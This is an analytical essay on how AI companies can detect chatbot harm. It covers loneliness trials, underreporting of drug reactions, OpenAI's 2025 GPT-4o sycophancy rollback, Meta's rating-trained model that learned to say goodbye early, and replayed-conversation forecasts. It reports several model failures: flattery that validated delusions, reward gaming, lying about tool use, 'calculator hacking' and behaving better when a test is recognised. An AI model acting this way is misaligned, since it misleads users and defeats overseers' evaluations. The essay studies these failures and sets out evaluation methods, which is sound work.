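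The March version also reported that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The differences were small, and because people chose how long to chat, loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. Participants also used it lightly, averaging just over five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, far less than Tom's three-hour sessions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which reports related research at OpenAI, drew on a survey of more than 4,000 users and an analysis of over three million conversations. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average across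 ordinary users could easily miss a serious effect on those few.

A November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), came closer to testing life without a chatbot by having 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became somewhat less lonely than those who stopped for one day, spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Since 84.4% of participants said they mainly used AI for productivity, a labeller would probably have found nothing harmful in most of their conversations, and most of the chatbot's answers may well have deserved a thumbs-up.

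*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), however, reports no significant overall change in loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. That trial had only 183 people, who chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could have missed an effect as small as the one in the deactivation trial. It also tested the effect of giving people a new daily chat, not of taking away a tool they already relied on.

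The most useful trials for judging approval ratings measure both what people like and what happens to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that a flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder, but most people still picked the flattering style when given a choice because it made them feel understood. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to like the chatbot less while finding it harder to part with. That person's ratings would fall as their attachment grew, so a company might assume they were losing interest.

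Trials this short can't show what happens over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and contacted them again about 12 months later. People who kept up intense use had lower well-being, which mostly went along with spending less time with others in person. Participants chose their own level of use, so unhappiness may have led to some of it.

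All four studies in the table below recruited through Prolific or CloudResearch, websites that pay people to take part in research.

| Study | Participants | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | US adults on CloudResearch, paid $100 | 2,539 | 981 (39%) after four weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults on Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race | 1,996 | 1,820 (91%) after four weeks |
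| Luettgau and colleagues | A representative UK sample from Prolific | 2,302 | About 95% after two to three weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | US users of Character.AI on Prolific | 1,182 | 439 (37%) after about a year |

Random assignment keeps the groups in a trial comparable even though everyone in them volunteered, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of a chatbot's users. A sample matched to the census on age may still differ from the population in loneliness. Dropout is more dangerous, because when a chatbot upsets someone and they quit, the study loses the evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of those who didn't return had left Prolific altogether, and the heaviest chatbot users were less likely to come back. They used a Heckman selection model to correct for this. The number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned,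 and it plausibly has little to do with their well-being. Such models need a predictor like this, though it can't rule out other differences between those who stayed and those who left.

A company could improve on these samples by inviting a random selection of its own users, following up with a subsample of those who don't respond, and asking respondents for permission to link their answers to their usage data.

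### What voluntary reports of harm can do

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports of harm for decades. *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* recounts how the World Health Organization set up an international programme to monitor drug reactions after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, and in many countries patients, can report any reaction they suspect a drug caused.

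Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the voluntary system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

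The share of drug reactions that get reported varies too much for regulators to estimate the total by assuming a fixed share, such as 6%. Sixty reports would mean about 330 reactions if 18% of them were reported and 3,000 if 2% were. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared British voluntary reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction and found that the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. The share can differ even between similar reactions. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's voluntary system received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin disease, while one Australian centre reported about 72% of its patients with severe skin reactions. To calculate a rate, regulators would also need to know how many people took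 the drug.

Reports can still reveal a previously unknown reaction, because finding one doesn't require counting every case. A few reports of an unusual illness soon after patients take the same new drug are enough to justify an investigation, as they were with the RotaShield vaccine. Reports are less useful when the harm is common anyway. Many people are lonely without using a chatbot, so a few reports from lonely users would not stand out the way a few reports of a chatbot threatening to expose someone's secrets would.

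Chatbots also have no equivalent of the clinicians who are medicine's best reporters of harm. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many warnings begin with a clinician who decides that an event might matter. A doctor sees the patient afterwards and knows what usually happens, whereas a chatbot user often has to judge the advice alone. Kirk and colleagues gave their participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and people pressed it only for technical problems. Yet the questionnaires showed that those who had discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. Nobody would press a button over a difference that small, and most people probably couldn't have noticed it.

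A company that wants reports like those doctors send should accept them from people who don't use its chatbot. Karl's former colleague, Tom's sister, or a therapist whose patient keeps quoting a chatbot may know more about the harm than the user would admit.

### People who can't say they were harmed

If the woman on warfarin has a blood clot, she may never connect it with the chatbot, so she would answer no if a survey asked whether the chatbot had harmed her. Questions about facts work better. If she says that she started taking St John's wort after the conversation, a pharmacist can recognise the danger even though she can't. Tom would deny that anything was wrong, but he might answer truthfully if someone asked how often he had seen his family that month.

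A survey, even with follow-up calls, will miss some of the worst-affected people, because they are dead, in hospital or no longer willing to open the app. Surveys also produce false positives, as labelling does, because some people tick the wrong box. If one conversation in 10,000 caused severe harm and 0.5% of respondents reported it by mistake, a survey about 10,000 conversations would collect about 50 false reports and one true one. The company would have to interview everyone who reported severe harm before it believed the number.

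Asking about distress also creates duties towards the people who answer. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a random survey of 10,000 weekly users would reach about 15 people with possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one of them discloses this in an answer, somebody has to read it quickly and know how to help. Even the invitation can do harm, because a message asking whether a user took the chatbot's advice to leave their partner could appear on a phone that the partner checks.

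Researchers' duty to protect participants also limits what they can learn. Luettgau and colleagues restricted their trial to a single conversation partly for safety reasons, and participants never received advice that the filter flagged as harmful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people from Prolific sought relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. In a pilot, the chatbot sometimes made emotional conversations more intense, so the researchers rewrote its instructions before the main trial. These decisions were right, but as a result the trials tested safer chatbots than the public may get. An ethics board wouldn't let researchers assign a man in Tom's condition to three hours with a chatbot that agrees with his delusions, so evidence about people like him has to come from those who already use such chatbots.

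## Evidence available before release: test groups, A/B tests and replayed conversations

Surveys and follow-up calls can detect harm only in people who have already used a chatbot, but a company has to decide on a new version before most users have tried it. It can ask a test group for ratings, run an A/B test (which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results), or replay old conversations with the new model and read its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a favourable A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

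### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse.

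The update then did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it too. That test looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI's safety checks dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users.

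The rollout, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call", began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model's replies flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

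*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says that its testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, a sycophancy test might have prevented the launch, whereas the employees' account implies that the company already had a specific warning and gave it less weight than the approval figures.

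### Ratings as a training target

OpenAI used thumbs ratings first to train the model and then to help decide whether to release it. Using them in training made them weaker evidence for the release decision, because training on ratings makes anything that earns a thumbs-up more common, whether or not it improves the answers. A high approval share afterwards could mean that the answers are better or that the model has learned what people like to reward. Testing on new users doesn't separate these two explanations, because new users enjoy flattery as much as the earlier ones did.

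Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer, though only about 0.1% of answers receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would. The predictions worked well at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Han and colleagues suggested using this score to screen new versions before release, alongside separate checks for helpfulness and safety.

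They then trained two versions to score well on the predictor, one with a small weight on hearts and one with a larger weight. An A/B test compared both with a version trained without the predictor, using at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
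| Small | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a separate model trained on expert judgements. Safety scores also fell in both versions, although the paper's introduction says training maintained helpfulness and safety. The 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%, and even that interval assumes the prompts are independent, although some came from the same people.

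People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the larger weight learned to say goodbye early, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. More importantly for safety, the predictor sometimes marked down correct refusals because users rarely reward them, and filtering the training data barely helped.

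The hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A chatbot trained this way therefore gains the most approval in conversations where users are most likely to confide in it, and where a reviewer would most want to know whether its answers deserved that approval.

A company can create a milder version of the same problem without training on ratings. Suppose it builds five candidate models that are equally accurate but flatter people to different degrees, then releases the one with the highest approval. That will probably be the most flattering one. If the company does this at every update, the chatbot can gradually become more flattering.

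Ratings are still useful for improving a model because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a company that trains a model on ratings needs other evidence to decide whether to release it. A sycophancy test can provide that evidence only as long as engineers don't train the model to pass that particular test. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores together. Like a limit on severe harm, this would prevent popularity from making up for a bad answer.

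### What random assignment repairs

An A/B test can involve two random choices. First, the company can pick test users at random from everyone who uses its chatbot. These users should resemble current users, unlike people who joined a waitlist. The first premise, that preview users use the product as later users will, then mostly holds, though not for people who join next year or for habits that take months to form. Second, the company can assign the test users at random to the old or new version. This makes the two groups alike, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the version.

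The second premise, that users who rate answers judge them as users who don't rate would, still can't be relied on. Users choose whether to rate, and a new version can change which users do. In the table, each version gives a million answers and dissatisfied users rate 1.2% of the time.

| Version | Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
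| Old | 60% | 2% | 12,000 | 4,800 | 71.4% |
| New, friendlier | 60% | 2.4% | 14,400 | 4,800 | 75.0% |
| New, more accurate | 65% | 1.6% | 10,400 | 4,200 | 71.2% |

The friendlier version satisfies no more people than the old one, but its approval share is 3.6 points higher because satisfied users are more likely to click, as they were when Meta's chatbot said goodbye. The difference is more than seven standard errors, so an analyst would correctly rule out chance but might wrongly conclude that the answers had improved. The more accurate version satisfies another 50,000 people per million answers, but its approval share does not rise, perhaps because people who get what they need straight away leave without rating.

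Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately, per answer shown, is more informative than the approval share alone. If the rise to 75% had come from better answers and clicking habits had not changed, the new version would have satisfied about 64% of people and thumbs-down would have fallen to roughly 4,290. They stayed at 4,800, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. But the same counts could arise if the version satisfied 64% of people, with satisfied users rating 2.24% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.34%. Random assignment therefore doesn't remove the odds formula's ambiguity between satisfaction and clicking habits.

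Companies can avoid the problem of missing ratings by measuring something they record for every user, such as whether the user returns the next day. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, says that the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also says that OpenAI looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This measure includes users who leave no ratings, but the third premise remains as weak as before. Tom, whose chatbot confirms his delusions, comes back every night, and HH also did well on this measure.

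A better use of an A/B test is to label a random sample of conversations from each version for harm. Because users are assigned to versions at random, this gives a fair comparison of harm regardless of who left ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 2 in 1,000, the company would need to label about 23,500 conversations from each version. For a doubling from 1 in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 from each, which is more than a small test may produce. The test also exposes real people to the new version before the company knows whether it harms them.

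### OpenAI's remedies

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models and give direct feedback before deployment. A few days later, the company said it planned to do this in some cases through an opt-in "alpha" phase. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, improve its A/B tests and give hands-on testing more weight. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch because of qualitative signals, even when the A/B results looked good.

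An alpha group has the same volunteer bias as any preview, so its approval share would be no better a guide to public opinion than Bing's was. Such a group might still have helped in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the users in the A/B test liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and complained right away. People who volunteer to give direct feedback are probably more like the vocal users. A few hundred of them, asked to describe what bothered them, could have spotted the flattery before launch. But a group of people who loved GPT-4o's warmth might have asked for more of it. OpenAI should therefore investigate what an alpha group notices but give little weight to how many of its members are happy.

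The promise to block launches addresses the decision that went wrong. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks. However, testers can also be wrong, and someone will dislike any change of tone. If two in ten testers dislike every update, a company that always defers to them will never release anything. But a company that always requires proof before delaying a launch will repeat the GPT-4o mistake. A sensible compromise is to delay the launch while someone turns the testers' hunch into something measurable. For example, "It agrees with me too much" can be turned into a test in an afternoon, by giving both versions 500 real requests for advice and counting how often each endorses a bad plan.

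Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because the public doesn't see the launches it blocks. The commercial pressure to launch has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

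OpenAI has measured sycophancy since the rollback. *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, reports that the company found sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Figures like these were missing in April, although the relative falls in real use don't show how many sycophantic replies remain.

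OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too cold, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI used approval much better here than in April, because users' complaints prompted the change and a separate test checked for flattery, which approval would have hidden. The result still depends on OpenAI's own test. Georgetown Law (2025) raised a similar concern about the company's later mental-health measurements, questioning how independent its clinical advisers were and noting OpenAI's warning that future figures might not be comparable with past ones.

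### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating before release how a model will behave (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a user's message, removing the old answer and everything that followed.
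2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an automated system search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Label the answers for each known kind of failure, using fixed instructions. The share of answers with that failure is the forecast.
5. After release, label real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

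In Ines's conversation, for example, the replay would keep her question about trains, the wrong date and her correction, but remove the insults, and the new model would reply to the correction. Ines doesn't have to rate anything, or even know that a new model exists. Random selection also makes ordinary requests as common in the replay as in real use, unlike in tests built from difficult prompts.

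Replayed conversations are also harder to distinguish from real use than conventional tests are. This matters because AI models can often recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and about 99 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests.

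Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. In the 13 cases where the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

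The 92% applies only to changes that turned out to be large, and nobody knows which those are before release. Across all changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16 of 27. A harder test is to compare the replay with a simple guess that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this guess in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. In the categories where the rate had changed a lot, it beat the guess in 8 of 11.

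The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for events this rare, but some forecasts missed by much more. The table gives examples for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Previous model, actual | New model, forecast | New model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
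| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was still too low by a factor of 21.

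The forecasting error for emotional reliance is more troubling here, because users tend to approve of this sort of harm. The forecast was for a slight fall, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed answers, it was based on some 21 cases, and the true rate would normally lie between about 6 and 16 per 100,000 after allowing for sampling error. The forecast for delusional beliefs would have been based on only about six cases, so chance could explain that error.

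Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real use. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay's software and the live product. They calculate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will behave.

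Williams and colleagues also registered only their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had made the replay look better than it was, and published this history with the results of each stage. In the March forecasts, too, the replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

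### The lower limit, and public data

A replay can find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says it couldn't measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. A failure at that rate could occur 12,500 times a day across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

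The limit is also close to the rates that a strict safety standard would need to test. Suppose a company allows at most 1 severe failure per 10,000 conversations, conversations average five answers, and each failure involves one bad answer. The maximum is then 1 severe failure per 50,000 answers. A replay of 200,000 answers from a chatbot exactly at that maximum would contain about four severe failures on average, but could easily contain two or seven. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to estimate rarer failures.

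Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of volunteers' chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations to forecast failure rates, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

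WildChat's conversations are several years old and come from people who differ from typical users, so it is surprising that replaying them works this well. It probably works because the conversations only need to resemble real ones closely enough to provoke the same mistakes, however the volunteers felt about the answers. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the method was least accurate where use had changed most. Errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the dataset contains little evidence about long ones. Across all the forecasts, 95% came within a factor of about 11 of the truth, but an error that large would leave an auditor unable to tell 1 failure in 10,000 answers from 1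 in 1,000.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged the answers, and the resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and that both rankings might mainly reflect common, ordinary failures. An auditor could use public data to run such a comparison before a launch, but only with the company's permission to access the unreleased model.

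### What a replay misses

A replay starts from conversations that people had with an earlier product. Bing's designers couldn't have used one with their own data in February 2023, because nobody had used the new Bing yet. A replay also can't include people who arrive because of the launch, or things people try only because the new model can do them. OpenAI's sample also left out people who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files and "temporary" chats. Someone with an embarrassing or dangerous problem might well choose a temporary chat, so excluding those chats could matter more than their number suggests.

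It is harder to measure how a new model would change the rest of the conversation. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the new model writes only one answer in each replay, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model challenged Tom's suspicions, he may have given up after ten minutes, leaving no three-hour conversation to replay. A new model that agreed with him might keep him talking until morning.

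Suppose people like Tom have conversations of 20 answers, and the old model never endorsed their delusions. The new model endorses them in 2% of its answers when it replays those conversations, so the replay forecasts a rate of 2%. After release, however, the first endorsement encourages the user to press further, and from then on the model endorses the delusion in 40% of its answers. The average is about 8%, four times the forecast, even though the replay correctly measured how often the model endorses a delusion it hasn't yet endorsed.

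Williams and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This may be true of most failures, which don't depend on a user's mood. But simulating several turns requires a program to play the user, and one that behaves like an average person may not behave like Tom. A replay also can't show whether a new model's more confident tone would make people more likely to act on a wrong answer.

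Replaying conversations would probably have exposed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, provided that somebody told the labellers to look for it or the automated search detected it. The flattery was strong enough for users to see in single answers. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI could have replayed a few thousand requests for advice with the old and new versions and counted how often each praised a bad idea, without waiting for users' opinions of the answers.

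OpenAI says it has used insights from replays in its deployment decisions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the system card for that model, released in 2026, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as its predecessor. This is useful evidence about a coding assistant, but engineers fixing software at OpenAI have little in common with people asking about their marriages. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model also cites challenging requests from real use and people's deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. This evidence shows the model's behaviour directly and doesn't depend on users' approval.

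### Ratings in a release decision

Ratings still have several uses before and after a launch. The first is finding conversations to read. A company can read every conversation that an alpha group rated thumbs-down, along with a random sample of those rated thumbs-up, since some harmful answers please people. In a larger product, it can include thumbs-down ratings in the risk score it uses to choose which conversations to label. This doesn't bias the estimated rate as long as the company weights the results correctly.

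Companies can also use ratings to compare versions on ordinary quality, especially where users can tell straight away whether an answer worked. If a new version gets fewer thumbs-down per answer on spreadsheet formulas in an A/B test, and about as many thumbs-up, it is probably better at formulas. The evidence is stronger if the engineers didn't train it on those ratings. Han and colleagues found that ratings also correlate with later behaviour: a 10-point higher share of thumbs-down on a person's first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still using Meta's chatbot in the second week. Companies have good commercial reasons to care about whether people keep using a chatbot, whatever it means for safety.

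During a gradual rollout, a sudden rise in thumbs-down should prompt a halt. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 4,800 thumbs-down per million answers, and the company pauses the rollout whenever a new version gets more than 5,300. Chance alone would almost never cause such a jump, and a needless pause would delay the release by only a few days. The rule would catch a version that crashes, insults many people or gives useless answers. It wouldn't catch one that severely harmed users in 1 of every 1,000 answers, even if a tenth of those users complained, because that would add only 100 thumbs-down per million. A company can therefore stop a launch because of bad ratings, but it shouldn't continue one just because the ratings are good. To continue, it needs labelled random samples and replays that put a low enough upper limit on severe harm, and tests designed to provoke failures too rare for the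 samples or replays to detect.

Companies can reply that wide release exposed the GPT-4o problem faster than any of these methods would have. OpenAI says real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, and it counted user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend. Complaints started at once, and the company acted within three days. This is a strength of user feedback, since millions of people try things that no tester would think of. A few ridiculous screenshots were enough to make the fault obvious.

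But OpenAI doesn't say that the approval share fell, and the feedback that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe consisted of complaints in words. Those complaints arrived after the update had reached a product with 500 million weekly users, and they led to a rollback because the flattery had become absurd. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, had come out in late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Around the time of the March release, he and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT. These people believed that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so it made GG the default again and didn't replace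 it with a less validating model until August.
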